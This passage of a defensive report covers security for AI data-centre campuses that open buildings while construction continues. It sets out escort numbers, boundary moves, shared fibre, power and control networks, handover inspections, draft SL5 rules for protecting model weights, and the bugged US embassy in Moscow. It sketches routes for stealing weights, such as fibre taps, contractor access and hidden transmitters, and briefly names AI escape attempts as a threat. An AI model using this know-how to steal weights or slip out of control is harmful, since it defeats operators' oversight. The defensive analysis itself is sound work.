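Escorting everyone would take almost five times as many people as the 1,000 long-term staff Oracle expects at the finished campus. Escorting 5 percent would take about 250 people, all of whom would need the highest clearance. Escorting 1 percent looks manageable. These numbers would fall by up to half if the second cleared person could cover a whole hall instead of one crew. Round-the-clock construction like that Musk describes at Memphis would raise them, since filling 32 posts for all 168 hours of the week takes about 134 people.

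The escort rule can therefore work on a phased campus only if gates, fences and badges already keep nearly everyone else on the construction side. Crew size matters too. In a hall the size of those at Abilene, which cover 106,000 square feet and hold up to 500 racks each, two escorts lose sight of a crew as soon as it splits between rows.

### How the boundary moves on an eight-building campus

This example uses an invented campus with eight buildings in two rows of four. Buildings 1 to 4 run west to east in the north row, and Buildings 5 to 8 stand opposite them in the south row. Staff enter at the north-west corner, next to Building 1, and builders enter at the south-east corner.

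When Building 1 opens, its north and west sides face the campus's outer fence. Its east side faces Building 2 and its south side faces Building 5, both still under construction. The boundary fence along those two sides must be far enough out to enclose Building 1's cooling machines and generators. It must also include a strip wide enough for people leaving by the fire exits to walk around to a meeting point on the live side without entering the construction zone. Cranes working on Building 2 must not swing loads over the enclosed equipment.

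Bringing in Building 2 takes several steps, and the order matters:

1. Crews build a new fence along Building 2's east and south sides while the old one between Buildings 1 and 2 still stands. For a few days, Building 2 is in a closed pocket that belongs to neither side.
2. The builders leave with their tools. Guards then search the building, including the ceiling spaces, and list whatever has to stay.
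3. The badge office removes every construction badge from Building 2's doors at once, and adds back the few people with snags to fix, by name and date.
4. Site managers open a new route for lorries that used to pass Building 2, then close the old one.
5. The security team moves cameras and guard posts to the new line, and checks after dark that they cover it.
6. The operator sends the fire and ambulance services a new map.
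7. Crews take down the old fence, and staff can walk between the two buildings.

The old fence comes down last because removing it first would leave Building 1 open on its east side until the job was done. The crew may want to remove it sooner to reuse its panels in the new fence.

The order in which buildings open also changes how much boundary there is to watch. This table shows how many sides of live buildings face a building under construction if the operator opens the whole north row before any of the south, and if it opens facing pairs (1 and 5, then 2 and 6, and so on).

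| Live buildings | Row by row | Facing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

If this campus opened on the dates that Epoch AI gives for Abilene, building row by row would leave about three exposed sides on an average day, and building in facing pairs would leave two. Building in pairs would therefore need about a third less fence, and on paper the choice costs nothing. But power lines and chip deliveries often determine which building comes first, and the security team may not learn the order until everyone else has agreed to it.

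Opening a single hall at a time is harder to manage. Each Abilene building has four halls joined by a central utility hall. If an operator with that layout opened hall A while crews were still fitting out hall C, the boundary between them would run through the shared utility hall. Under the hopscotch system, the crew in hall C would be the one that had just built hall A.

### The nuclear rule on building beside a working reactor

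US nuclear regulators faced a similar problem long ago, because power companies often build a new reactor next to one that is already running. Their rule, 10 CFR 52.79(a)(31), applies to companies seeking a combined licence, a single permission to build and run a reactor (eCFR, *Contents of applications; technical information in final safety analysis report*, as of July 2026). If a site will have several units, the applicant must evaluate the hazards that construction poses to equipment important to the safety of the working units. It must also describe the management controls that will keep those units within their "limiting conditions for operation", the minimum working equipment and performance with which a reactor may legally run.

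A newer rule for commercial reactors, in eCFR's *Construction*, requires plans and procedures against the same hazards. It adds two duties that would suit a phased campus. The licensee must have its physical security, cybersecurity and access programmes running before the first fuel goes into the reactor, which is equivalent to loading the first valuable model on an AI campus. The licensee must also protect finished systems from damage or tampering while construction continues around them.

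The rule on neighbouring units is mainly about accidents. It would cover hazards such as a crane dropping a load on a power line, but would do much less to stop a patient spy with a valid badge. Data centres could usefully borrow its stop condition. An operator could decide in advance that if Building 1 loses one of its two power feeds, all digging near the other stops until engineers repair the first. Site managers would then have a written rule to follow even when stopping work is expensive and the remaining feed seems fine. Nuclear construction is also slow enough for one evaluation to last. At Abilene, by Epoch AI's dates, the set of live buildings changed four times in just over 13 months after the first opening, and each change would have called for a new evaluation.

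### Reported break-ins

No public report appears to describe a construction worker entering a live hall at an AI campus without permission. The reported incidents involve theft, sabotage and protest, and most happened well away from running machines.

Five people entered a data-centre construction site in Loudoun County, Virginia, just after midnight and loaded over $100,000 worth of copper wire into a rented truck, according to FOX 5 DC's *3 arrested, 2 wanted for $100k copper heist*. Deputies arrived during the burglary, chased the truck until it crashed and arrested three of the five. Prada (2026) reports in *Thieves Are Now Targeting AI Data Center Construction Sites for Copper* that investigators recovered two stolen trailers carrying $1.3 million of data-centre supplies, including copper wire.

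In the most serious case, prosecutors in Arizona allege that on 21 June 2026 a 23-year-old man broke into a substation that serves data centres in Mesa and tried to attach an explosive device to a circuit breaker. He burned himself and called emergency services, and the explosion and fire caused $150,000 of damage, according to KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026). He is due to stand trial in March 2027. If the allegation is true, he could have interrupted computers in a data centre without entering it.

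The lack of any reported entry into a live hall is very weak evidence that none has happened. Copper thefts leave missing stock and a police report, but someone who walks into the wrong hall and out again may leave no trace, and if their badge opened the door, the system will have logged the visit as normal. Guards who did notice would report it to the operator, which has little reason to publish it. The Abilene workers who spoke to Chow did so anonymously because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. Even injuries, which are much easier to detect than a wrong entry, can be missing from the records. A delivery driver is suing over one that she says she suffered at Abilene on 7 October 2025, and it does not appear in the emergency call logs that Chow obtained.

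## Cables, power and control systems shared across the boundary

Fences, badges and escorts control where people go, but they don't protect the fibre-optic cables, power and cooling plant, and pump and breaker control networks that serve both sides of the boundary. A worker who never leaves the construction zone can cut off a live building, and an intruder may be able to spy on it through the same connections.

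### Fibre between buildings

A draft from NIST, the US standards agency, describes how chips inside a rack exchange data over very short links such as Nvidia's NVLink, while a separate high-speed network joins the racks (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*). When a training run uses several buildings, fibre carries this second network across the campus. Each kilometre adds about five microseconds of delay, and chips may sit idle while they wait, so engineers want short routes. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres.

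Cable routes are short and easy to protect while the live buildings stand side by side. They are harder to protect when an unfinished building stands between two live ones, or when the main network room is at the far end of the site, because crews may be digging drains and foundations close to a cable that a training run depends on. If they cut it, engineers may have to restart the run from the last checkpoint.

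Repairs can take more than a day. Ziply Fiber, a US network operator, describes a contractor who severed two main strands and destroyed the duct around them. Splicing the ends together was not enough, and the work took nearly 30 hours. The same contractor hit the network again during the repair. A campus operator with spare ducts and its own crew might be quicker.

Sites usually protect a link by running a second cable along another route. Suppose that diggers cut any given route once a year and each repair takes 30 hours. With one route, the link is down for 30 hours a year, or 0.34 percent of the time. With two routes in separate trenches, and if the cuts are unrelated, both are down together for 0.34 percent of 0.34 percent of the year, or about six minutes. If the two cables share a trench, one scoop cuts both, and the link is again down for 30 hours a year.

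Cuts to separate routes are often related, though. AVweb's *Severed Fiber Line Disrupts Raleigh-Durham Flights* mentions a September outage at an air traffic control centre in Philadelphia, where the main circuit failed and someone had also severed the backup fibre. Work indoors can also disable separate routes. According to ServerNews' *RTFM-ошибка гиперскейл-уровня* (2026), an engineer servicing Google Cloud equipment on 1 September 2026 disconnected all the optical cables for part of the cloud, and service suffered for four hours and 11 minutes. An operator therefore needs both a second trench and a rule that nobody works near one route while the other is down.

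A spy would rather copy the traffic on a cable than cut it. Open trenches, unlocked duct covers and half-finished cable rooms give someone the chance to tap the fibre unobserved. Training traffic includes partial results and model updates, so a long recording could reveal a lot about the model. The best defence is to keep builders away from the cable route. On the hypothetical eight-building campus described earlier, cables along the north edge would stay clear of construction on the south row. Crews could also lay empty ducts to the later buildings before Building 1 opens, so that nobody has to dig beside a working cable.

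### The SL5 draft's rules for weights and cables

Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping every system that reads a protected model's weights inside a Weight Enclave, an isolated network within a Red Zone. Each enclave must sit in a single physical facility. Enclaves at different facilities may not connect directly over a network, and hardware must cap how fast data can leave. Transfers too large for the cap must be made on encrypted storage devices under physical protection.

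The draft sets no figure for the cap. At one megabit per second, for example, copying out a two-terabyte model (16 trillion bits) would take about 185 days. The cap would also rule out ordinary training across the link, because chips in a shared run may repeatedly need to exchange updates as large as the model. Thiergart and colleagues accept that training across distant sites may prove infeasible under their rule. They offer one speculative alternative, in which couriers carry updates between sites once a day.

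On a phased campus, the definition of a facility affects how large a training run can be and what crosses the construction zone. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether an enclave needs separation at the level of the rack, the room or the building. If each building is its own facility, no training run can span two of them. At Abilene that would limit a run to about 103 MW, an eighth of the campus total, but only capped traffic would cross the construction zone. If the whole campus is one facility, a run can use all eight buildings, but the enclave grows each time a building is handed over, and its cables cross the ground between buildings.

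The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires all enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone to run through a protected distribution system, meaning hardened conduit with alarms, built to the US government instruction CNSSI 7003. Rooms built to ICD 705 normally need this only for unencrypted traffic. The draft extends the requirement to encrypted traffic and specifically includes links between buildings.

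The rule would be awkward to follow beside a building site, because piling and passing lorries could set off an alarm that responds to movement or vibration all day long. Guards would soon stop taking it seriously, or a manager would switch it off during working hours, when the most people are near the cable. A less sensitive alarm would miss careful tampering. Running the cable through a bridge or tunnel between the buildings avoids most of these problems, because crews don't dig there and a guard can see the whole length of the passage. If the conduit has to be buried, the operator could ban digging in a strip on either side and pause the enclave's traffic when a crew must work inside the strip.

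Crews must bury the conduit, and the security team must test its alarms, before it carries any protected traffic. A conduit laid early to serve Building 3 ends in a building where contractors are still working. Until that building passes its security acceptance, the operator should seal the conduit there and leave the cable unconnected at the live end. An empty duct into Building 2 also needs sealing, because it would otherwise leave a gap in the Red Zone's continuous barrier.

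### What encryption can replace

Encryption limits what an attacker can gain by reaching a cable in the trench. Thiergart and colleagues require at least two encryption devices in series on every link between facilities, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. They also require chips inside an enclave to encrypt everything they send each other. Someone who taps the cable would then record only scrambled data, and the receiving end would detect any changes made on the way. The chips must also verify each other's identity before they exchange data, which would keep an unauthorized machine on the construction side from joining the training run.

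If a campus counts as one facility, the requirement for two encryption devices would not apply between its buildings, and the chips' own encryption would have to protect the traffic. If the operator does install the devices, each must be in a room the operator already controls, because traffic on one side of the device may be readable. A device in an unfinished building should not receive its keys until the building passes security acceptance.

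Encryption can't keep a service running if a data cable is severed or a saboteur cuts the power or turns off the cooling. Encryption devices can also cause outages, since a device that fails closed blocks all traffic when it breaks. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how to provide backups for such devices.

Chips also have to decrypt data before they can compute with it, so the draft calls for chips that resist tampering and can block the host computer, the ordinary server that manages them, from reading their memory. Current products fall short of this. Thiergart and colleagues, citing Nvidia's technical documents of 2023 and 2025, write that its Blackwell chips depend on a protected part of the host's processor to isolate memory and check code. They add that commercial suppliers do not claim to defend against physical attacks. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene and Colossus 2 both use Blackwell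 chips. Encryption can therefore make up for weak physical security along a cable route, but not at the entrance to a data hall.

### Power and cooling plant

Power is harder to divide than data because whole campuses often depend on a few large installations. According to Epoch AI, satellite images of Abilene showed a substation that looked complete while crews were still fitting out Buildings 5 to 8. It was probably already feeding live buildings. Cooling is easier to separate at Abilene because each building has its own chillers.

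Colossus 2 got its early power from gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi. Engineering permits, cited in a press article in the AI Incident Database, showed plans for transmission lines from a Mississippi power plant to the Tennessee data centre while both were still under construction. By December 2026 the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional electricity supplier, had connected Colossus 2 to its grid. Elon Musk said the connection would add almost a gigawatt, but the supplier did not confirm that figure. Skidmore reports that the new power should also support two buildings that have yet to open, so running and unfinished halls will share it.

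When a construction site and a live hall share a power supply, a crane that touches an overhead line or an electrician who trips a breaker while testing new switchgear can cut power to the live hall. A new hall can also disturb its neighbours once it starts running, because AI chips start and stop work together, which makes their power use swing sharply. Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) cites an unnamed person who said that turbines at Colossus had developed cracks and that batteries now smooth the load. SpaceX did not respond to Fortune's questions. If these swings can damage turbines, burn-in tests in a new hall put extra strain on equipment that a live hall relies on.

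Construction work reportedly caused one outage at an AI campus. SpaceXAI's chatbot Grok went down for three and a half hours on 3 September 2026, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). The company blamed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to customers who rent capacity there, but did not disclose the cause. 杨's *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, drawing on reporting by the news outlet The Information, attributes the outage to construction work that accidentally affected a power line. Neither account identifies the building or the work the crew was doing.

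It is also unclear how far the damage spread. Anthropic's Claude had errors from about the same minute, and 杨 reports that the outage affected Anthropic and Google, but Engadget notes that Anthropic had not confirmed a link. OpenAI's services also failed that morning, and Epoch AI does not list OpenAI among the users of Colossus 2, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the outage caused Claude's errors.

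The Memphis sites had little spare equipment to keep them running after such an accident. Two days before the outage, The Information reported that some SpaceX sites had run for months without backup cooling and power, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock In Focus*. 杨 adds that the company's first two data centres opened with a fraction of the backup that other large cloud companies install, so one failed device could stop a whole cluster. Early power cuts delayed researchers for hours, and they lost some training progress. To build quickly, contractors had laid cooling pipes, power lines and network cables in the same area at the same time.

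Abilene had a longer outage unrelated to construction. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI scrap planned 600MW Abilene expansion* reports that winter weather disrupted liquid cooling equipment and took several buildings offline, although it lists only two as running. Cleanview describes the campus as offline for days at a time in its first winter. Weather that stops the cooling in a finished building is likely to affect temporary equipment more severely.

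An intruder could cause the same kinds of damage on purpose, as in the alleged attack on the substation in Mesa. A shared power line might also leak information. IAPS warns that attackers can work out secrets such as encryption keys by measuring the power that hardware draws. The signal would be much fainter at a distant substation than beside the rack, but Thiergart and colleagues still require dedicated equipment that smooths the supply to each Red Zone.

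The main protection is to give each live building its own transformers, breakers and backup supply, so that a fault in a building under construction trips only that building's circuits. Construction tools and site offices can run on a separate feed. Before crews cut the power to test a new building, engineers need to check that the cut can't reach a live one. Water for fire suppression needs the same care, because a crew that drains a pipe for the new building could cut off water to a live building's sprinklers. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet settled how far to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression shared between Red Zones. SpaceX's new data-centre managers are adding backup power and cooling, testing more fully before opening and relying less on temporary plant, which 杨 expects to slow expansion.

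### Control networks that contractors set up

A building-management network connects the sensors and controllers on pumps, fans, valves and breakers to screens where staff can monitor and adjust the equipment. During commissioning, contractors program the controllers from laptops, sometimes remotely. If the operator runs the whole campus from one control room, the new building's controllers join the same network as those in the live buildings, possibly while contractors are still working on the new ones.

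When a live hall shares a control system with a building under construction, an ordinary mistake could shut the hall down. A contractor who copies Building 2's settings into Building 3 may also copy the names of Building 2's pumps, and a command to stop a pump in Building 3 could then stop one in Building 2. When the coolant stops, the racks heat up quickly and the chips have to shut down to avoid damage.

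An intruder could start with a contractor's laptop or password. Abilene has about 90 subcontractors, and the operator can't inspect every computer they own. BRG's *When Cyber Meets Concrete* advises data-centre operators to assume that attackers will target their suppliers. BRG is a consultancy that sells such advice, but the assumption is reasonable here. Stealing weights this way would be harder than stopping the cooling, since a building-management network doesn't need to carry weights. The risk of theft grows if someone connects that network to the separate one that staff use to restart and update servers remotely. IAPS lists such server-management networks as a possible route for stealing weights, and also warns about weak points where responsibility is split among several suppliers.

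Public guidance on this subject is limited. Guo and Tomlinson exclude the control systems for power and cooling from their draft and leave them to a separate initiative.

A sensible design gives each building its own control network, with no cable to the others during construction. Contractors use the operator's laptops and log in with individual accounts, which the operator closes at handover. The campus control room can receive readings from the unfinished building through a device that passes data in one direction only, so staff can monitor its pumps without giving contractors a path into the control room's systems. Each building also needs protection that works without the network, such as a switch that cuts power to an overheating rack, and pumps that keep running at their last safe setting if commands stop arriving.

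Controlling a new building from the same room as the live ones requires a connection that carries readings and commands in both directions. That connection also gives any mistake or hidden change in the new building a path to the live ones. Before making it, engineers can compare every controller's program and settings with an approved copy and change the passwords that contractors used.

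## Security checks when a building is handed over

At a site like Abilene, thousands of people may have had access to a new building before it is handed over to an operator that wants to keep model weights there. Locking the doors on handover day keeps newcomers out, but it doesn't remove a radio that someone hid above a ceiling or cancel a password that an equipment supplier still has. Security acceptance therefore has to cover what people did in the building during construction, as well as how its locks and alarms work now.

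The building contract may not require security tests before handover. *A Customized Approach to Data Center Construction*, a Gravel2Gavel article by lawyers at the firm Pillsbury, advises owners to tie completion to tested performance, and suggests tests of backup systems, power and connectivity. It treats security as a separate duty and lists no security test among the conditions for completion. Unless the owner also makes security acceptance a milestone, a contractor could meet those conditions before anyone has tested the alarms.

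### From open walls to model weights

The first check has to happen months before handover, while the walls and ceilings are still open. An inspector compares each wall with the drawings and photographs every cable, pipe and box in it. If a cable isn't on the drawings, the contractor explains it or takes it out. Crews should close the wall as soon as the inspector has finished, because someone could add something to a wall that stays open overnight. A technician who finds an odd cable years later can check the photographs to see whether it was there when the wall was closed.

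Once the building is shut, testers open every door, including fire exits, roof hatches and loading docks, and time how long a guard takes to arrive. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), the official manual for ICD 705, allows 15 minutes if staff lock sensitive material in safes and five if they leave it out in the room. A running rack can't go in a safe, so five minutes is the better guide for a data hall. The manual extends the five minutes to 15 if the site has another layer of protection, such as a fenced compound with a controlled gate. On a phased campus, the outer fence is a poor reason to allow the longer time, because thousands of builders work inside it.

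Contractors commonly fit temporary lock cylinders or share master keys so that many trades can get around, and nobody knows how many copies exist. The operator next replaces the cylinders and issues its own badges. The computer that controls the badge readers also needs new passwords, because an installer who kept the old ones and could still reach the system remotely might give someone a valid badge without visiting the site.

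Contractors' accounts and remote links are harder to remove because the operator can delete only the ones it knows about. The Pillsbury lawyers warn about temporary systems, open network ports and default passwords, and want contracts to require controls and documentation throughout construction. Even good documentation will miss some links. A chiller supplier, for example, may have fitted a mobile-phone modem that monitors its machines under warranty without touching the campus network. Engineers therefore need to check the documentation against the equipment itself, cabinet by cabinet.

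Crews then remove the builders' Wi-Fi, site cameras and temporary cabling. The permanent cameras should be working first, so that the building isn't left unwatched. A search for hidden transmitters makes most sense after the temporary networks are gone, when few legitimate signals remain to confuse it.

Buildings often open with some defects unrepaired, so the security team records every defect it finds, who is responsible for the repair, and when it is due. A named person then signs off on the building, which means little if that person has no power to refuse. The operator should load model weights only after the sign-off.

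Racks may arrive months before fit-out ends, as they apparently did at Abilene, which complicates this order. Racks attract thieves and block access to the walls behind them, so wall inspections, new locks and working door alarms have to come before the first rack. The remaining steps can wait until the installers have left, as long as burn-in uses test programs or a publicly available model instead of the company's own weights. Where halls open one at a time, each hall needs its own round of checks.

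### What an operator can add later

Some security features are easy to fit in a running building, and others depend on decisions that designers made before the concrete set.

| Feature | What adding it to a live building involves |
|---|---|
| Cameras and badge readers | Crews mount them while the hall runs |
| Guards, escorts and searches | The operator hires, vets and trains people |
| Encryption devices on links | Engineers install them during a short network outage |
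| Separate cable routes | Crews dig trenches or build bridges beside working equipment |
| Shielded cabinets for racks | Technicians shut down each rack and refit its power, coolant and data connections |
| Continuous walls and ceilings | Crews close gaps around pipes and ducts that the hall is using |
| Radio shielding of a whole hall | In most cases, the operator empties and rebuilds the hall |
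| A record of who built the walls | Nobody can create it afterwards |

Radio shielding, for example, is difficult to retrofit. Computers give off faint radio signals, and a shield works as a closed metal box around them, so any gap lets signals out. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) writes that shielding must be part of a secure room's basic structure, including its walls, ceilings and doors, and concludes that many existing US secure rooms, if not most, will need a complete rebuild to comply.

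Pipes and wires make shielding harder, because a metal pipe that passes through the shield can carry signals out like an aerial. Slides on designing secure rooms from the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2026) list the usual remedies: filters on power lines, a short non-conducting section in a metal pipe, and waveguides, which are bundles of narrow metal tubes that let air through but block radio waves up to a certain frequency. Fitting a waveguide to an office duct is routine, but a liquid-cooled hall may have a great many pipes, and crews can't cut into them while the chips are running.

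Gaps big enough for a person to get through are also a security risk. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires bars, grilles or equivalent metalwork on most openings larger than 96 square inches, about a foot by eight inches, and a hatch so staff can inspect them. It also bans pipes and cables that serve other areas from passing through a secure room without approval. Abilene's shared utility halls would make that rule hard to follow after construction.

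Some preparation costs little. The manual lets builders leave spare conduit in a wall for later cables if they fill it with soundproofing and cap it. SAME advises designers to put the exact details on the drawings instead of telling contractors to "build to ICD 705". An electrician may not have read the manual but can follow a drawing of a filter. IAPS argues more broadly that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and that some cannot be added later.

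### Six months to reach SL5

The task force behind the SL5 draft wants AI companies to be able to switch on that level of protection within six months of deciding to. Yet Thiergart and colleagues also write that facilities, hardware and organisational capabilities need years of planning and cannot be retrofitted at short notice. Both statements can hold only if a company builds the expensive parts in advance and leaves them partly unused. It would then use the six months to tighten access rules, move work into the isolated network and run final checks.

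At Abilene, Building 1 opened about 15 months after the planned start of construction, and Building 4 opened about eight months after its roof was finished. At Building 4's pace, a company that decided on SL5 when the roof was finished would miss the six-month target even without adding any shielding.

The US government has given itself much longer, almost four years, to bring rooms that already hold secrets up to standard. The Security Industry Association (2026) reports that a January 2025 memorandum from the Director of National Intelligence requires all US secure rooms of this kind to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028.

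One option for a building that is already running but lacks the right structure is to empty and rebuild it. If the $3.9 billion value of an Abilene building and its chips fell evenly to zero over five years, each idle month would waste $65 million, so a year's closure would cost $780 million, not counting construction. Moving the racks to another hall would reduce the loss, but only if that hall had spare power and cooling.

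On a phased campus, a cheaper choice is to design the later buildings for SL5 and move the most sensitive models there. The older halls could keep serving models that need less protection. New Carlisle could still do this, since crews had barely started Buildings 19 to 32 in mid-2026. It is probably too late at Abilene, where all eight buildings had opened by November 2026, according to Epoch AI's estimate.

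A company could instead shield each rack separately, but Thiergart and colleagues require both a shielded facility and shielded racks for systems that process protected models. They apply only part of ICD 705 and haven't decided which part, so the requirements are still open to argument. Which parts are needed depends on whether a company fears only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage, escape attempts by AI systems and the theft of research ideas. Soundproofing, for example, protects conversations about research but does little to protect weights. A shorter list of requirements might make it feasible to upgrade some existing halls, though probably not within six months.

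### The US embassy in Moscow

An operator can open a wall to inspect it, but can't easily do the same with a concrete column. The US government faced this problem with its new embassy in Moscow, where Soviet workers built listening devices into the structure.

According to U.S. Embassy Moscow's *About the Embassy*, the two governments agreed in 1972 that the host country's contractor would build each embassy's structure with its own materials. The Americans laid their cornerstone in September 1979. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987) compares how the two sides guarded their building sites. The Soviets in Washington accepted only concrete poured on site, while the Americans let the Soviet contractor cast parts elsewhere with no American present. US blueprints labelled almost every office by name, so the builders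 could see where the sensitive rooms would be. About 30 Soviet staff supervised 100 American workers in Washington, while 20 to 30 US Navy construction troops watched 600 to 800 Soviet labourers in Moscow. The Moscow site's cameras and sensors soon stopped working after a series of "mishaps".

In *Introduction to 'Embassy Moscow'*, Congressman Henry Hyde (1990) recounts that in 1980 a defector from the KGB, the Soviet security service, urged the US to stop work on its Moscow embassy. Independent confirmation followed in 1982, but construction went on until August 1985. The Senate committee blamed this partly on the wish to complete the project. US intelligence agencies had also assumed they could find and disable any devices.

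That assumption proved wrong. Inspectors worked around the clock in an unheated building, keeping silent in case any devices were live, and found devices throughout the structure. The committee kept the details classified. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012), a later account based on congressional reports and State Department histories, describes steel reinforcing bars that workers had altered to act as transmitters, and devices where steel beams met. Workers had also mixed loose diodes, wrenches and pipes into the concrete to confuse detectors. In 1987 expert witnesses told the committee they had no confidence that any measure could make the building safe for secret conversations, and the committee recommended demolishing it.

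In December 1991, the head of the KGB gave the US ambassador the plans for the listening devices in the new US embassy building in Moscow, along with a case of the devices. The ambassador replied that even with this help, if he used the building, people would believe the KGB had kept a quarter of them back.

It is hard to say how much the devices cost the US. In 1987 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence said the whole complex was $100 million over budget, but *Overseas Construction* (1987), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO, attributes overruns to poor materials, slow site work and contract extensions as well as security. The cost of rebuilding is easier to link to the devices. The State Department estimated $270 million for demolition and reconstruction, a figure that GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1990) examines, and Congress eventually provided $240 million. The original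 budget for the office building was $65 million. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the total above $370 million.

The Americans had firms with top-secret clearance take the building down to the sixth-floor slab, then add four new floors and a penthouse for sensitive work. The lower floors were for public and less sensitive uses, much as an operator might keep older halls for ordinary models. Staff moved in only after officials had certified the security of the construction, accredited the building and confirmed that its systems worked. The move took place in May 2000, almost 15 years after work had stopped.

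### Construction security plans under ICD 705

ICD 705 tries to prevent this by putting security staff on the project before construction starts. Under the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's manual, a site security manager writes a construction security plan, and an accrediting official approves it before the construction contract is awarded. The plan sets out who may enter, how guards check them and how the project protects its drawings. The manager inspects the work regularly and reports any departure from the plan within three business days.

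The rules are strictest abroad. The site security manager keeps a list of everyone who works on the project, and the list becomes part of the building's permanent security file. Construction surveillance technicians, who know building work and are trained to spot hidden devices, watch workers without clearances and watch crews fill in trenches. Only Americans with clearances may close up and finish the walls. When materials can't be inspected, buyers choose them at random from a shop's existing stock without saying what they are for, so a hostile intelligence service can't prepare a tampered batch. Materials then stay in a locked store until crews need them.

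Under one rule, before a secure room abroad can expand into space that wasn't already tightly controlled, crews must strip out the new area as fully as possible and specialists must search it for listening devices. The demolition isn't necessary if the space was already controlled at the "secret" level. Every handover on an AI campus is an expansion of this kind, but no operator will strip out a hall it has just paid to finish. The alternative is to control the building from the day its walls go up.

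The requirements are lighter inside the United States. Under *ICS 705-1*, the standard that the manual implements, only projects abroad whose builders lack clearances need surveillance technicians. The manual still requires domestic projects to have a plan, a site security manager and regular inspections, but it lists identity checks and random searches only as measures to consider. An operator in Texas could therefore follow the domestic rules without having anyone watch the workers inside the walls.

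### Where the comparison with a data hall fails

In Moscow the adversary employed the builders, made the concrete parts and controlled the land around the site. No foreign state has that position at Abilene, so one would have to recruit individual workers or tamper with supplies, which makes a scheme on the Moscow scale much less likely. The two cases are most alike in their use of factory-made equipment. The operator's inspectors don't see the work on modules built off site unless they visit the factory. IAPS adds that AI data centres depend on some components from China.

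Scale is another difference. Watching Abilene's 6,400 daily workers as closely as the Soviets watched theirs in Washington would take about 1,900 people. Even the American ratio in Moscow, which failed, would take 160 to 320. For a hall meant to stop thieves and dishonest employees, photographs of open walls and a thorough final search are probably enough. Watching the builders full time makes sense mainly for buildings that have to withstand a state, and even there an operator would have to limit it to crews working on the secure halls' walls, floors, ceilings and cable routes.

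A hidden device would also serve a different purpose in a data hall than in an embassy, where microphones were useful because diplomats talk. A hall full of pumps and fans has little conversation worth recording. A small transmitter would take months or years to send out a model of several terabytes. It could send an encryption key of a few hundred bits almost at once, but the thief would still need a copy of the encrypted data. A device that cut the power or opened a valve would not need to send out any data, and sweeps for transmitters might miss it if it stayed silent until someone used it.

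Some ICD 705 rules don't suit a building of this size. The manual recommends that electrical supplies enter a secure room at a single point, to limit the number of holes in the wall. A building with over 100 MW of computers needs separate feeds so that one fault can't stop all of them. Designers would have to accept more openings and protect each one.

The two systems also differ in who approves the result. Under ICD 705, the site security manager writes the plan and a separate government official accredits the room. Thiergart and colleagues have either the company's chief security officer or the site security manager accredit the building, so the same person could write the plan and approve the building.

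## Temporary security measures that stay in place

Perimeter systems (fences, gates, sensors and cameras) are sometimes not working when a data centre goes live, so owners rely on temporary measures until the systems work. Dunton lists this among the predictable results of reusing specifications from other industries or older data centres, but doesn't say how many sites open this way.

People who work in temporary security see it more favourably. In *Where Construction Meets Security*, David Fortune, who runs the data-centre practice at the vendor PLUGOUT, calls it "the bridge" that protects people and equipment "until permanent systems come online". He recommends mobile trailers, towers and kits for the job. His description holds only if someone finishes the permanent system, and he doesn't discuss what happens if nobody does.

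### The main kinds

| Temporary measure | What it stands in for | What happens if it stays |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at a door | An alarm or lock that isn't finished | The guard's attention drifts, and managers stop chasing the alarm |
| Camera on a trailer | Fixed cameras linked to the control room | It may go on recording with nobody watching |
| Movable fence | A fixed fence with sensors | Nothing detects a person who climbs it |
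| Shared badge | A badge for each named person | The door log can't show who went in |
| Waived rule, such as leave to carry phones | The rule itself | New staff take the waiver for the rule |
| Short-lived building | A hall built to last | Guards have to make up for light walls for years |

Guards, trailer cameras, movable fences and light buildings are substitutes that do part of a permanent control's job, and they can be good enough to keep. Shared badges and waived rules are exceptions that remove a control without replacing it. The gap an exception leaves does not shrink over time, and more people learn about it the longer the exception lasts.

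### How a measure outlives its purpose

Suppose a contractor's site manager posts a guard at the loading dock of Building 1 because the door alarm isn't yet connected to the control room. Nobody intends the guard to be there a year later, but this is how it can happen:

1. The guard works well enough. Either nobody tries to get in or nobody notices when they do, and from the control room those look the same. The dock stops coming up at meetings.
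2. The site manager leaves with the contractor. The operator inherits a line on a guard rota, without the reason for it. The guard company has no cause to question a post that it is paid to fill.
3. The construction budget closes. Suppose that connecting the alarm would cost $100,000 and the guard costs $40 an hour. The post then costs about $29,000 a month, so in any single month it is cheaper to keep the guard. After four months the guard has cost more than the alarm.
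4. No date forces a review. The alarm may be on the handover defect list, but it looks less urgent than faults that nobody is covering.
5. The next building copies the arrangement. Its designers start from Building 1's drawings, which now show a guard post at the dock.

Dunton's findings fit the last two steps. Operators told her they had found missing or wrongly installed security components only after the warranty ended, when they had little chance of recovering the cost. There is also some pressure to remove temporary measures. She reports that a main reason operators buy new security technology is to depend less on guards, so a manager who pays for the dock post may eventually ask whether it is still needed.

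Construction clears away some temporary measures, such as fences that have to move with the boundary. Badge exceptions and extra guards don't obstruct construction, so they are more likely to remain after it ends.

### Fire watches at US reactors

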